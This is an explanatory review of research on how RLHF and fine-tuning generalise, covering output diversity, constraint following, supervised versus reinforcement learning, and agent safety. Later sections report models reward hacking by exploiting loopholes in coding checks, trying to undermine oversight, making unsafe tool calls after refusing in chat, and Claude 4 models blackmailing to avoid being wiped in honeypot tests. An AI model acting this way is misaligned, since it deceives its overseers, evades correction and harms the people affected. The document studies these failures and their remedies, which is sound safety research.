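| New Reddit posts | Best-of-16, RLHF, supervised | – |
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, supervised | Similar for all three |
| New generated instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | – |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, supervised | Much smaller for RLHF |

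RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test, but a model that is better overall will also do better on unfamiliar inputs. The last column is therefore the fairer measure of generalisation, and RLHF has a clear advantage in it only on Sequential Instructions. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers, the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against the supervised model were about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution test. Kirk and colleagues call the results "mixed" once they control for in-distribution performance. They suggest that RLHF helps most when the new inputs are very different from the training data. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one test.

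The reward model was only slightly less accurate on news comparisons (71.6%) than on Reddit comparisons (75.8%), and people also agree with each other less often about news summaries. The drop in best-of-16's performance on news therefore probably came from the supervised model that wrote the candidates, since the reward model can only select from the candidates it is given.

The news result is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4 was the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is small, and GPT-4's gap amounts to four summaries, but some of RLHF's lead on news could reflect GPT-4's preferences. Overall, GPT-4 agreed with people on 69% to 74% of individual summaries, which the researchers consider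 good.

They also repeated the summarising experiment with five sizes of another language model, OPT. They trained each model on only part of the Reddit data (the shorter posts, the more negative posts, or those from a relationship forum) and tested it on the rest. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again came first, RLHF second and supervised fine-tuning last. Changing the forum or sentiment made almost no difference to the supervised models, but they did worse on longer posts.

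It is still unclear why RLHF might generalise better. One hypothesis, which Kirk and colleagues cite from Yoav Goldberg, is that imitation can train a model to make claims its knowledge doesn't support. If a labeller's answer names an obscure author absent from the model's knowledge, imitation teaches the model to produce a name anyway. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it has less of this effect. Kirk and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

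### Fewer different answers

The same study found that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues had the summarising models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One of their measures counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. Another uses a separate network to estimate how much the summaries differ in meaning. For the largest OPT model, the scores were:

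| Measure | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, supervised | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, the model wrote nearly the same summary each time it saw the same post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the supervised model's. With LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety between posts. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence of *mode collapse*, a drift towards one style of output whatever the input. That conclusion is weak for larger models, because the smallest OPT model lost variety between posts but the largest did not.

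The formula for the ideal policy predicts a loss of variety on a single prompt, because a small KL coefficient concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. A larger coefficient should therefore restore some variety. Kirk and colleagues found instead that it reduced both the quality of the summaries and their variety for each post, and they do not explain why.

Someone who wants one summary of a post won't notice a loss of variety in a model's answers, but it matters to a writer who asks for ten story ideas and to a developer who uses best-of-N sampling, which works only if the candidates differ. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in their instruction-following models, but they suspect their measures don't work well on longer answers.

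In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted variety only among answers of acceptable quality. They argue that variety is of little use if the answers are bad, since random text is as varied as text can be. Their tests included 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not the program's purpose. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results, even if their code differed. The tests also included 100 creative writing prompts, for which an AI model judged quality and similarity.

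On this measure, models trained on preferences were more varied than supervised or pretrained ones. An invented example shows how this fits with the earlier finding. Suppose a supervised model writes 100 programs, of which 40 work, and those 40 do 36 different things. After preference training, 80 work, and they do 60 different things. The number of distinct working programs rises from 36 to 60, although the share of working programs that are distinct falls from 90% to 75%. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern for code, where preference-trained models' working programs were less varied, but there were so many more of them that the total variety rose.

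Their result does not overturn Kirk and colleagues', because it answers a different question. It also depends on how often the supervised model fails. If 95% of its programs already worked, preference training could add few more, and the loss of variety among good answers would matter more. Some comparisons also involve models from different developers. For Llama 2, the PPO model came from Meta and the supervised model from another organisation, so their training data differed. The published formula for comparing pairs of programs also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so failures can raise a model's diversity score.

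Training stages other than reinforcement learning may also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### New constraints for a familiar skill

InstructGPT's trouble with several conditions at once is easier to study when a program can check the conditions. The IFEval benchmark has 25 types of constraint, and many models score above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models had learned to follow constraints in general or only those 25. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 real user prompts. Under one constraint, for example,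 the answer must contain two statements for every question it includes. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints. The gap in scores does not prove this on its own, because IFBench deliberately includes difficult constraints, and a model that had never seen either test might also do worse on it.

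Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 further types of constraint for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with those from IFEval. They used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The reward came from code that checked each constraint, not from people or a model of their preferences. The middle column of results below shows the effect of this reward. AlpacaEval 2 is a general chat test scored by an AI judge.

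| Test | Before | Code reward | Code and preference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training the model on some constraints clearly helped it follow others. It still followed fewer than half of the new constraints, compared with more than 90% of those it was trained on.

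Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts never have more than three. Changing only the numbers in a familiar constraint can lower performance. In one run, the training prompts set limits of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set limits of between 1 and 20. This model did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the one trained on the test range alone, and often better.

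The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is a case of over-optimisation. One prompt was a maths problem about a flower shop's profits, with several added constraints, including a minimum length and a list of words to use. The trained model repeated the required words over and over instead of solving the problem. To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model. An answer that met the constraints got a bonus if the reward model scored it highly and lost half a point if not. This nearly restored the chat score but lost most of the gain on new constraints. The researchers call the combination a good balance, which seems generous because the IFBench score rose by only 4.5 points.

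The main experiment uses code to reward the model, so it can't show how well people's preferences carry over to new prompts. It is still evidence about scenario overfitting, because the trained model did much worse on new constraints even though code that checks a word limit doesn't score answers wrongly, as a reward model can.

The study also compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with DPO, using the same prompts and checks. When both started from the Tülu model that had already been through DPO, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and further DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3. GRPO was thus much better at the familiar constraints in IFEval but only slightly better at the new ones in IFBench. When both started from the supervised model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench.

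### Does supervised training only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model that can read text and images on two tasks, then changed a rule in each for the test. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

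The table shows performance under the changed rule, as the percentage of card games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

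Supervised training almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate with relative directions. Reinforcement learning improved performance on every task, but only slightly in the card game, where the model still failed at least 85% of the games. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some supervised training first to make the model's output format stable. A program supplied the reward, as in the IFBench study.

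In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt used new labels, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, the supervised model still wrote "up" and "down".

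To check whether the model had forgotten how to play Sokoban, the researchers built a fake version of the test in which they asked for numbers but accepted only the original words. The model did almost as well on this as on the original puzzle. It could still solve Sokoban but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the four direction words with random words in each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. The supervised model then had to read the instructions, and it did much better when the moves had new names. Its score on the fake test collapsed, as it should have. For harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, the model needed demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

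For this comparison, Lin and colleagues took the reasoning demonstrations from a model they had already trained on each task with reinforcement learning, keeping only its correct solutions. Their results show that imitation can pass on a general skill, but not that developers could have obtained the demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute much of the difference to data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that reinforcement learning usually uses far more attempted solutions than supervised training. In their experiments with Qwen models, supervised training generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total number of attempts. Supervised training did even better when the demonstrations came from a careful mix of sources instead of one larger model. Larger datasets included more of the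 unusual solution methods, which helped on new problems.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes important differences among earlier comparisons. Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and other studies trained only briefly. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it could apply a new one more widely. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, still treats reinforcement learning as generalising better, but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised data.

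There is therefore better evidence that supervised training on prompts with a fixed part can teach a model to ignore that part than that supervised training memorises in general. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered many tasks, so training on them was less likely to cause this failure than training on thousands of card games under one rule. None of the studies of this failure trained on human preferences, so Kirk and colleagues' mixed results are more direct evidence about RLHF.

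### A guarantee for prompts of the same kind

A mathematical result from 2026 makes it clearer what more prompts can and cannot do. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study a policy trained on $n$ prompts. For each prompt $x$, let $f(x)$ be the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. Training raises the average of $f$ over the $n$ prompts, but a developer cares about its average over all the prompts users might send. Under certain conditions, the gap between the two is at most

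$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]\right| = \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The symbol on the right leaves out constants and logarithms. Four times as many prompts roughly halve the limit.

The proof uses *algorithmic stability*, which describes how little $f$ changes when a developer replaces one training prompt and trains again. If $f$ hardly changes on any prompt, the policy can't have depended much on the one that was replaced, so its result on the training prompts is a fair estimate of its result on new ones. Li and colleagues show that the change in $f$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

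Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that training can use this true reward directly. The theorem therefore does not account for errors in a learned reward model. The policy also has a simple mathematical form with one adjustable weight per feature, unlike a real language model. They confirmed the predicted rate only in small simulations.

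The guarantee also depends on how long training runs. For stochastic gradient ascent, which updates on one prompt at a time, the bound has an extra term that shrinks very slowly. Under the theorem, making that term as small as the one above takes about $n^4$ updates. That would be nearly $10^{18}$ for InstructGPT's 31,144 prompts, but the actual run made 4,000. Such bounds are often very pessimistic, but this one is little help in predicting how well a run of realistic length will generalise.

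The most important condition is *feature coverage*. It requires the features of every possible prompt and answer to be almost entirely a combination of features that vary among the policy's answers to the training prompts. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$.

A prompt of a new kind can break this condition. Suppose the reward has one feature for clear writing and another for correcting a false premise. If no training prompt contains a false premise, the second feature is zero for every answer the policy writes in training. The gradient that adjusts the policy is

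$$V(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ holds the policy's current weights, $\theta^*$ the correct ones, and $V$ measures how much the features vary among its answers. Since correcting a premise never varies, its part of the gradient is zero, and training leaves that weight wherever it started. The policy may write beautifully clear answers about eating socks. A million more prompts without false premises would not change this, because the leftover part doesn't shrink.

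The average on the left of the formula has the same limitation. It covers new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so a low value doesn't show that the model will do well on a source with different kinds of request. Even a few training examples of a new kind may not give a useful guarantee. If a feature varies in only a handful of training prompts, the constant that the formula leaves out becomes very large, and the limit can be too loose to rule out failure.

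## Why good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agent tasks

The prompts used to train InstructGPT asked only for text. In an agent task, the model might also search files, run code or send email over several steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the one before. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a chat answer can do harm only through the user, while an agent can do harm directly.

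Developers want the good behaviour a model learns in chat to extend to agent tasks, but RLHF on chat prompts does not reward this. Suppose two policies have the same distribution of answers to every chat prompt used in training. When given tools, one asks before deleting a user's files and the other deletes them without asking. Both earn the same average reward, even from a perfect reward model, and incur the same KL penalty, because no training prompt involves deleting files.

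The trained policy's behaviour with tools therefore depends on the starting model and on how training on chat prompts affects the network's behaviour elsewhere. The effect is often helpful. For example, InstructGPT could answer questions about code after very little training on them. Good behaviour may therefore carry over to agent tasks, but a high reward in chat does not guarantee that it will.

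### How training shifts weight between policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, make this exact with a simplified model. They treat the policy as a weighted mixture of fixed component policies:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + w_2\,\pi_2(y \mid x) + \cdots$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model follows component $\pi_i$. Training changes only a set of numbers $\eta_i$, called logits, which determine the weights:

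$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\eta_i)}{\exp(\eta_1) + \exp(\eta_2) + \cdots}$$

If component $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts, the whole mixture earns $\bar R = \sum_j w_j r_j$.

Because the weights add up to one, raising one logit increases that component's weight and reduces all the others:

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i(1 - w_i), \qquad \frac{\partial w_j}{\partial \eta_i} = -w_i w_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

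Training moves each logit in the direction that increases $\bar R$, at a rate equal to the derivative:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i r_i - w_i \sum_j w_j r_j = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

A component's logit rises if the component's reward is above average, and it changes faster if the model already uses that component often.

Suppose two components are both careful in chat, but the second is reckless with tools and its chat answers are slightly better written. Their rewards on chat prompts are 0.8 and 1.0, and each starts with a weight of 50%. The average reward is 0.9, so the logits change at rates of $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.9) = -0.05$ and $0.5 \times (1.0 - 0.9) = 0.05$. With a step size of 10, the logits move from 0 and 0 to −0.5 and 0.5. The second component's weight rises to 73%, although training never rewarded its recklessness with tools.

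Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if this training continues, the weight of every component with a lower reward than the best one shrinks to zero. If both components in the example had received a reward of 1.0, both rates would have been zero, and no amount of chat training would have changed the weights.

### A model built to fail

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on a real network, Google's small language model Gemma 3 1B, using a set of multiple-choice questions. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each question. The questions under the two labels were identical.

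The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer starts with the policy's name, which shows which policy the model is following. The 1,500 training examples covered both policies equally, and afterwards the model chose each name about half the time.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, not on the name. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to 0, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

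The model had not lost the ability to answer. Its accuracy of 0.63 was close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, and it refused the same questions under label B. Accuracy under label A did not double when Alice's share did. The researchers explain that they measured accuracy by always taking the most probable next token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the two policies. When they sampled answers at random instead, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

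The result held for three other models. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other.

Barzdukas and colleagues built these models to fail in this way, and they call the design deliberately simple and artificial. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve behaviour on the training prompts while destroying it elsewhere, but it does not show how often this happens by accident. An ordinary model does not have two neatly separated policies, and its training also changes the policies themselves.

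### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Ordinary models do show a gap between chat and tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that also pressured the model to comply. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval.

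The last two columns of the table count only requests that the model had refused in chat:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, ordinary prompt | Unsafe tool call, prompt with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

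A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but on the requests they had refused, Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring than it looks because, with an ordinary prompt, it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

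Adding safety reminders to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen, compared with a neutral system prompt.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording of the request changed along with the setting. Some of the gap could come from the wording. The models also came from different developers with different training, so the results can't be attributed to RLHF in particular.

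In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while making a tool call that carried it out. Differences in prompt wording cannot explain this result, because the refusal and the action were responses to the same prompt. The researchers counted 219 such cases even with safety reminders in the system prompt.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. The pattern was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and in all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the models from calling tools at all. The weaker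 pattern is therefore probably part of the explanation, but in most of these models a large part remains unexplained.

### RLHF on a model that had learned to cheat

The most direct evidence about RLHF comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production training. The automatic checks had loopholes that the models learned to use to pass without solving the problem. This resembles over-optimisation, except that the models exploited mistakes in a program rather than in a reward model. The researchers told the models about the loopholes beforehand, either through synthetic documents added to their training text or through hints in the prompt.

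Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agent tests. The typical amount was lower. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites the same experiment and adds that nobody yet knows how large this gap generally is, or how it depends on the amount of training.

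The mixture model offers one explanation. Suppose the model that has learned to cheat is a mixture of three components:

| Component | Starting weight | Reward on chat prompts | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves badly everywhere | 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Behaves well only in chat | 30% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Behaves well everywhere | 20% | 1 | 0.10 |

RLHF on chat prompts removes the first component, so the model passes every chat test. This training cannot favour the component that behaves well everywhere over the one that behaves well only in chat, because both earn the same reward. The chat-only component started with the larger weight, so the gap between their weights grows. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two equally good components start with different weights. The weights in the table are invented, and nobody has shown that the Anthropic models contained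 such components.

If this explanation is right, adding agent tasks to the RLHF prompts should help, because a model that behaves well only in chat would then get less reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied RLHF safety training was effective, as were preventing the cheating and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Kutasov and colleagues blame a similar lack of variety for the blackmail by Claude 4 models in fictional tests.

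### Behaviour that returns when the test looks like the training

Agent tasks differ from the chat prompts used for RLHF, but they also resemble the coding tasks on which the models learned to cheat, which may be a second reason the misalignment survived on agent tests. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this kind of resemblance matters.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mix of code with undisclosed security flaws and ordinary helpful chat answers. They asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the share rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same system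 prompt.

The chat examples had therefore suppressed the misalignment in ordinary conversation but not in contexts that looked like code. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. It can occur without tools, since all of these tests were single questions. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad would struggle to guess what context brings the behaviour back.

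Their training was supervised, so it isn't a direct test of RLHF. But the result suggests that the difference between behaviour in chat and in agent tasks may be one case of a more general pattern, in which additional training changes behaviour mainly in contexts like its own examples.

### Does the order of training matter?

MacDiarmid and colleagues applied RLHF after the models had learned to cheat, yet the safety training did not work everywhere. Putting safety training last may still help. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Misaligned answers became very rare, at 0.41% even with the Python format, compared with 22.3% for the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code.

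This suggests that putting the good examples last works better than mixing them in, but the two experiments did not compare the same data in different orders. The remaining misalignment occurred mostly with the Python format, where two of the eight questions still produced a noticeable share of misaligned answers. The rate was close to zero without that format.

Safety training can also survive later helpfulness training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* studied legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a risky way, using 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The researchers trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the improvement in safety remained. They had expected to lose most of it, as earlier work had found in chat.

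The experiments differ too much to show which order of training is best, but they give some reason to think that the kinds of situation safety training covers matter at least as much as its timing. Much of the misalignment on Anthropic's agent tests remained after chat training at the end, while the effects of safety training in an agent setting mostly lasted through later training.

### Replications that disagree

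Later studies have tried to reproduce the first half of Anthropic's result, that learning to cheat on coding tasks leads to wider misbehaviour. None reports repeating the RLHF stage, so the figures of zero in chat and up to 70% on agent tests still come from only one company's experiment.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, did a partial replication at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so they trained open models (two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS) on public programming problems with three loopholes. For comparison, they trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

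When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, despite being instructed not to. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. The runs the researchers highlight as most misaligned averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across six tests, and the largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed.

In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, while neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved in two tests that ask questions and two that place the model in an agent's role:

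| Run | Question tests | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% and 5.5% | 4% and 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% and 7.5% | 10% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% and 1.5% | 9% and 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% and 1.5% | 15% and 15% |

One agent test accounts for most of the increase over the comparison models. Anthropic found a similar pattern after RLHF, but some tests may be easier to fail than others. The smaller Olmo's comparison models also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so its high scores are harder to attribute to cheating.

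Jose and Stastny obtained a clearer replication with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and prompts that hinted at the loopholes. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat, or when the loopholes were closed. Inoculation prompting largely prevented the increase, as it had at Anthropic, although Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit.

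Another team found that models can learn to cheat without developing the wider misbehaviour. They trained the largest GPT-OSS model and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints about loopholes. The models discovered many ways to cheat and also tried to cheat in some new environments. But they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after the training. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code.

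### What might explain the difference

Telling a model about loopholes could matter because it presents separate tricks as one kind of behaviour, cheating, which the model may already associate with bad characters in its pretraining text. A model that finds the tricks on its own may learn them only as ways to pass tests. Some evidence supports this idea. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of their four models more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny wrote documents that described cheating as acceptable and useful. Their model then spoke of cheating more favourably, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents.

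The starting model also seems to matter, because hints cannot explain everything. In the UK experiment, the largest GPT-OSS model changed little even when the prompt described the loopholes. The same model showed no wider misbehaviour when trained without hints. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS extensively before releasing it, which may have weakened any link between cheating and other bad behaviour.

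The variety of loopholes also differed. The UK models could succeed with three tricks that worked on every problem, while the models trained without hints needed many. Learning one trick that always works might encourage a general habit of cheating, whereas learning dozens might produce separate skills. But Anthropic's production tasks were probably varied too, and its models still became misaligned.

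Golechha and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may play a part. When they compared two runs, the model trained with a penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and they suspect that such cheating spreads less to other behaviour. This could explain some of the variation within their own results, but not why the models trained without hints behaved well, because those models had no KL penalty in training.

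Finally, the studies measured misbehaviour differently. Golechha and colleagues counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or deception, after finding that the original scoring often classed confused answers as malicious. Jose and Stastny's average also includes ratings for behaviour that is merely disappointing or needs attention, so their scores of 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated can't be compared directly with the UK percentages. For a clearer comparison, researchers could train the same starting model on the same tasks, with and without hints, and score both versions with the same tests.

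## Training on scenarios that resemble the test

The obvious way to fix a model that fails a safety test is to train it on more situations like those in the test. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues compared the results with those from training on quite different material.

They relied mainly on three *honeypot evaluations*, tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave and record whether it does. In one blackmail scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads emails showing that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the approval of the organisation's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model fails if it threatens to expose the affair. The second test gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the third gives it a chance to frame someone for a crime.

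### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have carried over from training meant to improve the model's abilities. Or the safety training might not have covered enough situations, so that in an unfamiliar one the model reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining.

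They now think the gap between chat training and agent tests is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training was chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting. But a model can respond to an agent test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and many of the stories about AI in its pretraining text are science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

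Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, which used a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude, though the model still misbehaved quite often under that name. In the second, the researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to be about blackmail. After the same later fine-tuning, it misbehaved significantly less than a model that had not been trained on the stories.

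The remedy could have worked without showing what caused the problem, so the researchers also needed evidence against the other two explanations. They trained a small Claude model further with reinforcement learning, and its behaviour improved, even in a version that had received no special preparation. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have made the behaviour worse. The run is much weaker evidence about training for abilities such as coding, because it used only environments aimed at harmlessness.

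### Near-copies of the test

The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test. In each, an assistant has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI's work. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, after an AI judge had removed any in which the assistant acted unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

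Selecting the transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude, judged poorly which behaviour was appropriate in such situations. So adding agent scenarios to RLHF might not have been enough, because the reward model would have scored the answers unreliably.

The researchers got much better results by changing the answers. They gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote them, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to answer this way without it. The best instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a larger set of these answers, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

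Two of their sample answers show the difference. In the first, written without an extra instruction, an assistant that inspects damaged ships lists a rival system's failings and then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In the second, written with such an instruction, an assistant reasons that changing performance data would be falsifying records, objects that the data make an unfair comparison, and decides to raise this through proper channels. Both behave well, but only the second explains in any detail why the tempting option is wrong. These explanations were part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning for all of these datasets.

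The most efficient training data barely resembled the test. In these chats, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The approval rule was introduced after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a new limit and says the decision belongs with several teams and perhaps regulators. It suggests allowing automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

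| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

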